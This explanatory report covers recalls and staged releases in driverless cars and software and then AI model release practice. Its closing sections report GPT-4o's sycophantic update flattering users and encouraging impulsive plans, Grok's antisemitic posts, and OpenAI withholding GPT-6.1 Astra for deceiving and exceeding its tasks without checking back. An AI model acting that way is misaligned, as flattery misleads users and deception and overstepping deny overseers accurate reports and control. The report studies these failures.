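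The same hazard led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car had collided with anything. Fortune reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but continued rides on city streets. At the end of the month, Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one of the two recalls still had no repair.

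A recall without a repair can be safer than one with a hasty repair. If Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they cannot drive into freeway construction zones, and this protection does not depend on new software. The restriction costs Waymo money, which gives it a reason to finish the repair.

The two cases also differed in who had the authority to stop the cars. California could order Waymo off its freeways, while the Austin school district could only make a request, which Waymo refused.

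### China's limits on testing by customers

On 29 March 2025 an SU7, an electric car made by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it detected an obstacle where roadworks had closed part of the road. It warned the driver, who took over about a second later, and within a few more seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. As in NHTSA's investigation of FSD, the warning came too late to be of much use.

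China's industry ministry called in the main carmakers on 16 April. According to reports of the meeting, it told them to test driver assistance thoroughly before release and to state its limits clearly. It also told them to stop using customers to test unfinished features and to stop advertising driver assistance as if it were autonomous driving. The ministry wanted carmakers to send fewer remote updates, and to test each one properly and have it approved or registered first. They were also told to treat emergency safety updates as recalls.

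In September 2025 China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 SU7s because their highway assistance might fail to recognise a hazard, warn the driver or respond adequately in some extreme situations. Xiaomi repaired the cars by remote update, nearly six months after the crash.

These rules come close to banning carmakers from releasing driver assistance early and improving it with data from customers. Tesla did this openly for years and labelled FSD a "beta", the software industry's word for an unfinished version. China's approach protects people who never agreed to be part of a test, including those in other cars. But it may delay repairs, because a company has to finish its paperwork before it can remove a known fault. The delay would be shorter if the rules required tests and notice but let urgent repairs go ahead under close monitoring.

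Nobody can yet say whether the Chinese rules have prevented crashes, because China publishes nothing comparable to NHTSA's crash reports. The United States may move partway toward similar rules. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the White House budget office (OMB), lists a plan for NHTSA to seek comments on repeatable tests of automated driving and on ways to predict and track its safety in use.

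### Counting crashes against miles

Companies testing automated cars in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. This gives researchers a rare chance to study crashes alongside miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these records with the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. Its approach comes from epidemiology, where researchers have to judge whether a disease is spreading when many cases go unreported and others are reported late.

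The study covered 75 incidents involving automated vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, which generated 565 media reports. For December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage figures, it fitted one straight line to the monthly number of incidents and another to the number per million miles. The monthly count was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years.

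The researchers suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. That is plausible, but the evidence for a falling rate is weak. If the true rate had stayed constant, chance would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time. The press may also have lost interest in minor incidents as robotaxis became familiar, which would lower the measured rate even if the cars were no safer. The study is more convincing in showing that incident counts need to be compared with mileage, because a flat count can conceal a rate that is rising, falling or steady.

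News reports were also slow, appearing on average 170 days after the incident, although a few very late articles could account for much of that delay. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have released several newer versions by then, so a regulator relying on the press would often be investigating software that was no longer in use.

Delay was not the main problem, however, because the two records never matched well even when Abraham and colleagues shifted them against each other by up to six months in either direction. From January 2019 onwards, California companies reported at least one collision every month and sometimes as many as 22. The news-based database never had more than four incidents in a month, and it had none in more than half of the months. The state's collision record also changed abruptly in mid-2023, but the news-based record did not. The researchers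 think the change probably reflects Cruise's suspension.

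## Software outages and studies of frequent release

Carmakers borrowed the remote update from the software industry, where some teams release new versions several times a day. Users don't notice most of these releases, and a typical failure makes a website unusable for a few minutes. The industry has developed practices that keep failures small. Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024 had each skipped some of these practices, and at each company a routine change caused a disaster.

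### One release from start to finish

Suppose programmers at an online pharmacy want to change how its website estimates delivery dates. A careful team would release the change like this:

1. A programmer writes the new code, perhaps thirty lines, and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to check.
2. Automated tests run within minutes. Some check a single rule, such as never promising Sunday delivery. Others place whole imaginary orders. If a test fails, the change goes no further.
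3. A colleague reads the code and approves it.
4. The release system installs the new version on 1% of the company's servers. Engineers call these servers the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. The other servers keep running the old version.
5. For the next half hour, monitoring software compares error rates and response times in the two groups. If the canary does worse by more than a limit the team has set in advance, the system reinstalls the old version without waiting for anyone's permission.
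6. If the canary does well, the system extends the release to 10% of servers, then half, then all of them, with a pause at each stage.

Small changes are easier to review and debug. A colleague can read thirty lines carefully, and if errors rise after the release, the team has only one change to investigate.

The automatic rollback responds only to what the software measures. If the new code crashes, the system will probably restore the old version within minutes. If the new code gives every parcel a delivery date that is two days too early, no error appears, and the company finds out when customers complain. A rollback also restores only the program, so the wrong dates stay in the order records and in emails already sent to customers.

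### Downtime budgets and blame-free post-mortems

No service works all the time, so many teams decide how much failure they will accept. Google's engineers popularised this idea in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), where they call the allowance an error budget. If the pharmacy wants 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, 0.1% of them can fail, which equals about 43 minutes of complete failure. Once the team has used up the budget, it stops releasing new features until the service is back within its target. Urgent repairs can still go ahead.

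The error budget gives teams a reason to release a new version to a few servers first. If a version fails every request for ten minutes, it uses ten minutes of the budget when it is on every server, almost a quarter of the month's allowance, but only six seconds when it is on 1% of them. The budget also sets in advance the point at which releases must stop, so nobody has to argue for stopping at the time, though managers can still overrule it. It makes sense only for failures that people can add up and tolerate, which rules out harms such as fatal overdoses in a hospital.

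After a serious failure, the team writes a post-mortem that records what happened minute by minute, why each person's actions seemed reasonable at the time, and who will make each repair. Many software companies avoid assigning personal blame, a practice they took from aviation and medicine. They do this mainly to get better information, since a technician who expects to lose her job for skipping a server has good reason not to mention it. Managers remain responsible for making the repairs, and the company can still owe its customers compensation.

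### Knight Capital's forgotten server

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took customers' orders and sent them to exchanges in smaller pieces. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

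In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, old code that Knight intended to delete at the same time. Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Installing the code in stages did not expose it to the programme's orders, because the programme had not yet begun.

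From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each.

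Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. It also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still used the switch, which activated Power Peg in the old version, so the rollback spread the fault to those servers too.

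Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses whatever the cause. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute during the faulty trading. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, which later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response and the lack of a second check, but did not name the technician.

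### CrowdStrike's update to every customer at once

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer instead of a single program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike tested new code extensively, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, files describing new patterns of attack, were checked by an automatic validator and then sent straight to customers. At a U.S. House hearing in September 2024, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, said that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these files a day and had sent each one to all customers in one session.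 Customers who ran an older version of the code therefore still received new content immediately.

CrowdStrike treated its content files as data, but a data file can still crash the program that reads it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of content file that had 21 fields, while the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests, and in the first four files of this type that CrowdStrike released, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 a new file required a comparison in the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values. The four earlier releases were not evidence of safety, because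 none of them could have triggered the fault.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble dispatching help. Parametrix, an insurance company, put the losses at $5.4 billion.

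Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. Those computers were stuck in what Computer Weekly called a boot loop, crashing each time they tried to start. A computer had to stay online long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed first. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart the machine, preferably with a network cable because it would connect faster. If that failed, someone had to start Windows in a special recovery mode, delete the faulty file and restart. On a computer with an encrypted disk, this might also require a recovery key. Firms had to repeat the work machine by machine. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and a week later about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

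A staged rollout would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the same machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. If it had tried the file on its own Windows computers first, customers would probably have noticed nothing. CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because attackers can exploit a new technique until the defences can detect it. But even a short trial would have helped, because a fault that crashes computers almost at once takes little time to find.

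CrowdStrike has since made changes at several points:

- Its tools check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and the program no longer reads past the end of the list.
- Tests cover every field with something other than a wildcard.
- Content updates go to CrowdStrike itself first, then to early adopters and then to other customers, with time at each stage to look for problems and roll back.
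- Customers can delay content updates or refuse them. Meyers said that CrowdStrike cannot override this choice, and that customers who wait also go without the latest protection.
- The software can detect repeated crashes and switch the computer into a safe mode without human help, as CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes.

The automatic recovery matters most if another bad update gets through, because it addresses the reason the first rollback failed. The evidence for these improvements comes mainly from CrowdStrike, which also hired two outside firms to review its code and processes. It has explained the miscount in detail but has said much less about why it exempted content updates from the stages it thought necessary for code.

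CrowdStrike could have learned from the experience of a competitor, Symantec. Representative Eric Swalwell told the U.S. House hearing that a faulty Symantec update had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in increments and adding an automatic way to restore a crashed system. In 2024, CrowdStrike's content updates had neither protection.

### Patching in a hurry

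A series of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 raised the possibility that security repairs were causing failures. The outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. AI tools have been finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations are racing to patch them before attackers can use them. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching.

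That explanation does not cover the other failures. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Kuo (2026) argued in *Patch Me If You Can* that patching connected the outages, but the official explanations he listed included a network upgrade, a router and a software release.

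Five outages in a week may also be a coincidence. If outages large enough to make national news happened independently, about once a week on average, a week with five or more would still occur roughly once every five years. Nobody has published the true average, so the cluster alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

A hurried security patch is risky because it is a release like any other and can contain a new fault. It is also harder to release in stages, because attackers can compare the patched program with the old version to find the flaw, which may endanger machines that don't yet have the patch. A rollout that normally takes days may therefore have to finish in hours. The team can shorten each stage and still keep the canary and the ability to roll back.

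### What the DORA surveys measure

The best-known attempt to compare software teams, whether or not they have had disasters, is an annual survey by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google. DORA measures speed by how often a team releases and how long a finished change takes to reach users. It measures stability mainly by the share of releases that cause a failure needing urgent repair and how long the team takes to recover.

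In 2024 DORA's statistical analysis sorted the respondents' teams into four groups:

| Group | Share of respondents | Frequency of release | Releases that cause a failure | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several times a day, on demand | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 22% | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | 35% | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | 25% | Monthly to twice a year | 40% | A week to a month |

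DORA has found for years that speed and stability tend to go together, contrary to what many managers expect. In 2024, the fastest group had the fewest failures per release and the slowest had the most, although the group that released weekly to monthly had half the failure rate of the next faster group. The usual explanation for the overall pattern is that frequent releases are small, so faults are easier to find and undo.

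A failure rate per release also makes teams that release often look better than a count of their failures would. A team that releases three times a day with a 5% failure rate has about four or five failures a month, while a team that releases once a month with a 40% failure rate has one about every two and a half months. The faster team could still cause less disruption, because its failures are shorter and probably smaller.

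The survey cannot establish that frequent release makes software more stable, because good engineers, modern software and patient managers could each improve both speed and stability. A slow team that started to release every day without the tests and automatic rollback might do much worse. The answers are also self-reported. One person usually estimates both a team's speed and its failures, and someone proud of the team may be generous about both. People who volunteer for a survey about software delivery probably care about it more than most.

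DORA's results on AI-assisted coding were less encouraging. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 1.5% drop in speed and a 7.2% drop in stability. It suggested that releases grew larger because AI made it easy to write more code at once. In 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, greater use was associated with higher speed but still lower stability. These figures are correlations too, and struggling teams may have turned to AI for help.

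### More code from AI, fewer human checks

Two studies from 2026 used records of what programmers did instead of asking them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

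Demirer and colleagues think the bottleneck is people, who still have to review the code and decide when to release it. If commits rise to 2.8 times their former number and releases to 1.3 times, the average release contains more than twice as many commits. This is a safety concern because small releases are supposed to be what makes frequent release safe. The calculation is rough, since many commits are never released and the study excludes most software that companies write for internal use. The study also measured quality only indirectly, through downloads and ratings.

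*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company gave its programmers AI tools without spending limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them. The pull requests also became larger, so developers had not reached the goal by splitting up their work. It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI. The researchers estimate that AI raised output to somewhere between 1.5 times its earlier level and the full doubling.

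The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Other programmers report the same pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

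Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that the company later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. This is fairly good evidence that quality did not collapse, though a steady share of a growing total still means more failures. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimated that a developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

Many kinds of harm also don't show up as reverts. Programmers often fix a fault by adding new code instead of reverting the old code. They can't revert a fault that nobody has noticed, and reviewers who approve code without comment may notice fewer faults. Code that works today can be so hard to understand that somebody later breaks it, as happened with Power Peg, which sat broken on Knight's servers for seven years. He and colleagues had no data on outages and warned that they could not rule out such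 harms.

A revert rate doesn't measure severity either, because a change that misspelt a button and one that crashed a hospital computer each count once. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If the file of 19 July was the only one it withdrew in 2024, its revert rate for the year was about 0.025%.

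## How AI developers test, release and withdraw models

AI developers use many of the methods that the online pharmacy used for its delivery dates. But they have no full specification to test a model against, so they have to choose which dangers to look for, and they can miss a fault because nobody thought to measure it.

### What OpenAI tests before release

One detailed description of current practice is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. It deals with severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

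For each danger except manipulation, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. In cybersecurity, a tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources do. A tier 2 model could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. OpenAI then decides on a release roughly as follows:

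1. Staff run quick tests whose scores stand in for the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it.
2. To settle the tier, staff also weigh slower evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and evaluations by outside organisations.
3. They estimate how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.
4. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI holds the model back until it has better safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and what could later make that reasoning invalid.

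OpenAI treats a model's test results as a minimum measure of its ability, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better. It has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a higher tier when it could not rule that out.

Other parts of the framework are looser. It allows but does not require OpenAI to consult outside experts, and it sets no minimum testing time. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation, so it would learn about that risk partly from harm to the public. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models in Europe, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models every few weeks could use that exemption repeatedly while people kept using the older model.

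OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages for releasing a new model. Researchers first keep the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Staff then use it under close monitoring, and finally the public gets access. OpenAI requires a review before each move to the next stage.

OpenAI's leaders have the final say in these decisions, and no outside body in the United States has to agree. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the federal review of new models was voluntary and its details were unpublished. Developers can also decline testing by other governments. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

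### Testing time and the pace of releases

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that testers had six months with it and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework shortly after such reports.

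OpenAI described its outside testing in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk. It said that government institutes in the United States and Britain and several private groups had received early versions of its o3 model, as well as the final candidates for release. An early version gives testers more time, but further training can change the model, so they need to repeat at least some of the tests on the final one. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

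Models now arrive faster, but comparable testing times for late 2026 are hard to find. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A developer can test several models at once, so Google may have tested each one for longer than the roughly two weeks between releases. If it had given every model the six months that GPT-4 reportedly had, it would have been testing about fifteen at any time. Automated tests could handle that many, but the few specialists who know how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons probably could not.

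Developers sometimes slow down for their most capable models. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and released it in September. Such delays don't resolve the 2025 complaint, which also covered ordinary releases. Developers could resolve it with little effort by stating in each system card when each group of testers received the final version.

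### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as the company's first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

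Anthropic soon used this power heavily. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. These terms were better than those for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when any company could withdraw partway through and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions.

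Even with the redactions, the public learned that Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was less certain than its published one. In August, Anthropic had written that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold.

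An earlier review also found the published evidence insufficient. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research if the company's February report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They study different things, such as whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring catches them when they don't. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

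Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to widen the arrangements. The restriction is still serious, because an employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the conversation. At the Miami bridge, the crucial remark about the cracks survived only in one firm's minutes of a meeting.

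Payment is another weakness, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better.

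*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed grading audits by how much they rely on what the company tells the auditors. It placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest of four levels. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. The paper also warned that a finding could become misleading within days or weeks as the model and its uses change. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from more auditing, but the warning is hard to dispute when a developer releases several models within a few months.

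### GPT-4o and the users who liked being flattered

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas, agreed with people's doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. It later concluded that this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

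According to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, the update's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked these testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call", as FXStreet (2025) reported.

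The comparison with the old version could not have caught this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the experts' impressions. He is right about this case, but somebody thinks the model feels odd in most releases, so that impression alone is hard to act on. A dedicated test for sycophancy would have made the warning much harder to dismiss.

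OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation), which reduced the problem within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release tests and promised a trial phase for volunteers. Franzen reported that it also said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if its metrics were good. OpenAI had not announced the April update in any detail because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it concluded that it should explain even small updates to users.

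### Three faults at Anthropic that looked like normal variation

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models; the models themselves had not changed.

- From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers it had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic shared out the work made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
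- On 25 August a wrong setting on some servers began to corrupt replies, so that an English answer might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- At about the same time, a software change exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The chips then sometimes left out the most likely next word when choosing one.

The faults overlapped, and each caused different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic said this produced "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

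A simple example helps explain the delay. Suppose that 1% of normal replies lead to a complaint, and 10% of faulty ones do. When 0.8% of replies are faulty, the complaint rate rises from 1% to about 1.07%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. When 16% are faulty, the complaint rate rises to about 2.4%. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent.

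Anthropic's own tests had not detected the decline in Claude's output quality, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Anthropic corrected the settings on 2 September and the routing on 4 September, but the repairs did not reach every platform until 18 September. On 12 September, Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of the faults affected a further model. Ten minutes later, it announced that it had found the causes.

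Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. Continuous testing addresses a gap in most pre-release testing, because a model can pass every laboratory test and still give bad answers when the servers running it are faulty.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published its explanation on X four days later.

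According to xAI, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off that afternoon, about sixteen hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions, reran the conversations that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

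The cause resembles that of Knight Capital's failure, in which an update also revived obsolete code left in the system. xAI had less excuse for the delay in stopping the bot, because it had promised in May 2025 that a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock. It made that promise after Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

A line added to Grok's main instructions on 6 July may also have contributed. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed the line on 8 July, but its explanation blamed the old instructions. Outsiders can ask whether the line contributed only because xAI publishes Grok's main instructions, and they cannot run the experiments that would answer the question.

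### How far to trust a developer's own account

| | GPT-4o update | First Claude fault | Grok instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. |
| Detection by the developer | By 27 April, about two days later | Late August, about three weeks later | The next morning |
| First correction | Night of 27 April | 4 September, after 30 days | Bot switched off after 16 hours |
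| Full correction | About 29 April | 18 September, after 44 days | By 12 July |

As one would expect, developers acted sooner when the fault was more obvious, and the Claude fault was by far the hardest to see in any one conversation. None of these developers caught the fault with a test before release.

Post-mortems are good evidence of how failures happened. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, could have discovered the compiler bug. As in the law firm's report on Cruise, the most believable parts are the ones that embarrass the company, such as OpenAI's admission about its expert testers.

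The three post-mortems are much weaker evidence about how often things go wrong. A developer usually writes one because the public has already noticed something, so a fault that users cannot see may never get one. The detection times in the table are therefore probably shorter than the true average. None of the post-mortems includes a count of people harmed. OpenAI did not estimate how many users had acted on the model's encouragement, a number that matters more than how many days the update lasted. It is also difficult for outsiders to check whether developers have made the repairs they promised, but the case of xAI's monitoring team is a reason to try.

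### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That would have made its faults more dangerous, because people who leave a model to work alone have fewer chances to notice what it is doing and have to rely on its report afterwards.

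Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected several academics' views. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but objected that it depended entirely on the company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

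The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a major launch at OpenAI, which sceptics of voluntary commitments had reason to doubt. It hurt the company less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. It also gives little indication of how strict OpenAI's standard is, because the company has not published the levels of deception it would accept. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its other models passed comfortably or only just.

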